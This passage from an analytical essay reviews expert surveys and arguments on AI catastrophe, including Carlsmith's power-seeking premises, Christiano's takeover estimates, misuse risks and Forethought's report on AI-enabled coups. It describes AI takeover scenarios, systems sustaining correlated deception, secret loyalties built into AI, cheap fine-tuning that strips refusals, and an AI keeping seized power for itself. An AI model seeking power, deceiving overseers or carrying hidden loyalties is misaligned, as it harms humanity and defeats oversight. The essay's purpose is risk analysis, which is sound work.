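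The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" also caused some confusion. It included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, even a nuclear war that an aligned AI, built in time, would have prevented. One respondent remembered not knowing whether to count such cases.

### Whether the essays changed minds

About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This is the best available sign of a change of opinion, but it relies on people remembering what they used to think. As Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out, these respondents may still have believed in a fast takeoff. They may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first.

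Apparently no comparable survey exists from before 2018. The larger surveys of 2012–2014 and 2016–2017 that Alexander describes asked how likely a very bad outcome was, without dividing it by cause. According to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey from around 2008 asked people at a conference on global catastrophes to estimate the chance that "superintelligent AI" would cause human extinction by 2100. That question excluded most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey.

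Some people said the 2018 essays had changed their minds. When LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2018, one nominated Grace's announcement with the comment "Updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". The commenter was apparently Rohin Shah, since the next commenter seconded Rohin. Another user said Christiano's arguments had significantly shifted many people's opinions. But someone else moved the other way after reading Christiano, because they had expected his best case for a gradual takeoff to be more convincing.

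People who nominate a post for an award have usually found it useful, so these comments can't show how typical such changes were. Shah's parenthesis also matters because someone who starts from ignorance is forming a first opinion, which is easier than giving up an old one.

Adamczewski described a shift in the arguments in February 2019, a month before Christiano published *What failure looks like*, so that essay cannot have started the shift. By August 2020, respondents had also seen OpenAI's language models improve from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which could have made gradual progress seem more likely whatever they had read.

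The essays' influence is clearest in the scenarios offered to respondents. Two of the five came directly from Christiano's essay, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that nearly all the alternatives to "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Researchers might have lost confidence in a sudden takeover anyway, but Christiano gave them a specific alternative in which AI was still misaligned.

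### Estimates by Carlsmith and Christiano

Surveys cover many people briefly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, examined one kind of catastrophe at length and estimated its probability. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concentrated on AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, which he applies to the period up to 2070:

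1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable price, AI that is better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would do so but still looks attractive enough to use.
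4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying all six gives the overall risk. For example, six probabilities of 60% give about 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Carlsmith's estimate was also about 5%, though he called it highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

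None of the premises requires a sudden jump or a single dominant system. The fourth and fifth concern the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, so a hundred systems of similar strength could satisfy them. Carlsmith accepted that some arguments had changed over the years, but for him and various people he knew, the basic concern about powerful agents with the wrong objectives had stayed about the same.

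One reviewer thought people would correct such systems more easily than Carlsmith assumed, because the systems would not emerge in isolation. In the reviewer's view, catastrophe would require either many systems keeping up a correlated deception for a long time or a very fast intelligence explosion. If this is right, someone who expects catastrophe without a very fast explosion has to rely on something close to Part II of *What failure looks like*.

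Carlsmith didn't estimate the risk from misuse, so his figure can't show which danger is larger. In April 2023 Christiano published estimates for several kinds of bad outcome, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
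| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way while technology is changing quickly | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

AI takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, or about 48%, which is close to the share the median respondent gave to misalignment in 2020. The other 24 points cover more than misuse. Christiano's examples of other ways to ruin the future include a permanent dystopia, which a dictator might create on purpose, but also people driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments.

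He told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% in the first row had much to do with his own work. Even so, it would be misleading to take *What failure looks like* as his view of all the danger from AI, because he assigned slightly more than half of the total probability of bad outcomes to things other than AI takeover.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

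RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what worried AI researchers most about the technology. Only 3% named a threat to human existence from advanced, out-of-control AI, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. These answers show only each person's main worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

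In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5% (3 ÷ 24), so the top choice was only about twice as common as chance would predict.

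The first two results fit the idea that widespread AI makes misuse a bigger problem. But the question covers only five years, so an expert who expects misaligned AI to take over in 2035 could reasonably leave that out. The experts were also choosing from all kinds of harm, so their answers aren't estimates of what is most likely to ruin humanity's future.

Many AI researchers have also never come across the main arguments about misalignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that power is useful for most goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry about the subject are also more likely to read about it.

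In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees where the field should put its effort. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Forty-three of them wanted to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), this risk scored +0.78 on average, while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

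The two scores are not probabilities. Suppose a respondent thinks misaligned AI accounts for 60% of the risk and human takeover for 40%, but believes nine out of ten researchers work on misalignment. She might still vote to move some of them to human takeover. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected it later wanted to spend substantially less on it.

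One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and promoted essays about human takeover before surveying them about it. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of those essays, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. The survey shows that human takeover had become a major concern in one influential part of the field, but it can't show how far the field as a whole has moved.

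### Dangerous technology in more hands

The strongest argument for giving misaligned AI less attention is that even a perfectly obedient AI would make its users more powerful. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, begins with Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis, which holds that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but artificial superintelligence (ASI) would speed up science and might discover one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find.

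Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI to help it create a pandemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including people with scientific training, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. It killed dozens of people with chemical weapons, but its attacks had limited success. He worries AI will supply the competence such groups have usually lacked.

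Developers can train AI to refuse these requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this to work for long. Armies and open-source developers will disagree about which requests are too dangerous, and people can remove the restrictions from a model they have downloaded. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an existing model far more helpful to someone seeking a dangerous pathogen.

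The spread of AI matters because the risk of disaster rises with the number of groups that have access to a recipe for ruin. Suppose each group with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in any given year. The chance of a disaster that year is about 1% with ten such groups and about 63% with a thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Competition among many developers might stop any one AI from dominating the world, but it would make this problem worse.

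Nielsen also thinks alignment research can increase the danger. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to give better answers. This technique made ChatGPT much more polite and useful, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race to build more powerful AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a similar dilemma. Misaligned AGI might disempower everyone, but people might use aligned AGI to cause a catastrophe, and some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

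Nielsen thinks the main problem is how much destructive power AI provides, whoever uses it. He denies that he is simply more worried about misuse than about misaligned AI. His argument therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of the 2020 survey's division between AI and people.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people will deal with these dangers as they arise, for example by controlling laboratory equipment and using AI to improve their defences. He replies that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and he expects a major discontinuity in what individuals can do. Gradual progress would weaken this reply because, although it might give more people dangerous tools, it would also give police and public health agencies more practice with weaker versions of them. That practice, and a few years' warning, would help little if no defence against a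 weapon is possible.

### AI-enabled coups

The research group Forethought was more concerned about people who already have power. Its 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*, explains how a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company might use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The LessWrong post introducing the report described this danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

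Forethought's researchers identify three ways AI would make coups easier. First, a leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Second, a company's chief executive could give AI a secret loyalty, which each generation of systems could pass on to the next until the military was using robots that would obey the executive in a crisis. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines. They might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup while other forces stayed out of it.

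The danger of a coup is greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors. This resembles Bostrom's old argument, with a person in place of the misaligned AI. Gradual and widespread progress would therefore make some coups less likely, but it would also give more terrorists access to dangerous technology. It would give less protection against a president who already commands the army. Such a president would need a larger number of loyal machines than the domestic opposition has, and it wouldn't matter if several foreign countries had equally good AI.

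### Why some researchers still put misaligned takeover first

Even if a coup were as likely as an AI takeover, it might not be as bad. Forethought's post said that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One LessWrong reader responded with an example. Suppose a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. If an AI takeover has a 20% chance, the expected loss is 20%. A coup that ended the race to build AI, and so removed that risk, would reduce the loss to 10%. The reader therefore thought the case for preventing coups was particularly weak on these assumptions.

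Another participant found a problem with this calculation. A person who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI and can't easily ask other people to check it, because most of them would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would then have a very good chance to keep the power for itself. If it hands power to the coup's leader instead, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Successful coups would therefore mostly happen where nobody would otherwise have taken over. The first reader answered that other countries might continue the race after a coup, and that a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place as long as the ruler was useful.

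Some researchers give misaligned takeover the most weight because they think it is likely and close. Responding to the February 2026 survey, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and said it was the main reason he expected huge numbers of deaths in that time. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 estimates was more sceptical of the alternatives, arguing that the world is robust and that something would have to actively try to derail it. The commenter argued that a misaligned superintelligence would try continually, whereas terrorists are few and usually not very competent. Nielsen would reply that AI could change both their number and their competence.

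Another reason to work on alignment first is that some other problems would come later. When someone suggested working on the danger that people would drive themselves crazy after building AI, a reader replied that this was probably much harder to influence now than AI takeover, because it would happen when people could already use a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. That labour would only help if the AI were trustworthy. This reasoning doesn't apply to coups or engineered pandemics, because either could happen before anyone has superhuman help.

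Better alignment might also prevent some misuse directly. One reader of Forethought's post suggested training AI to have good values of its own, so that it would refuse to help with a coup whoever gave the order. This goes further than intent alignment. Another reader objected that people might be unable to correct such an AI if its values were terrible. Accepting correction makes an AI safer if its developers made a mistake, but also more useful to an operator who wants to seize power.
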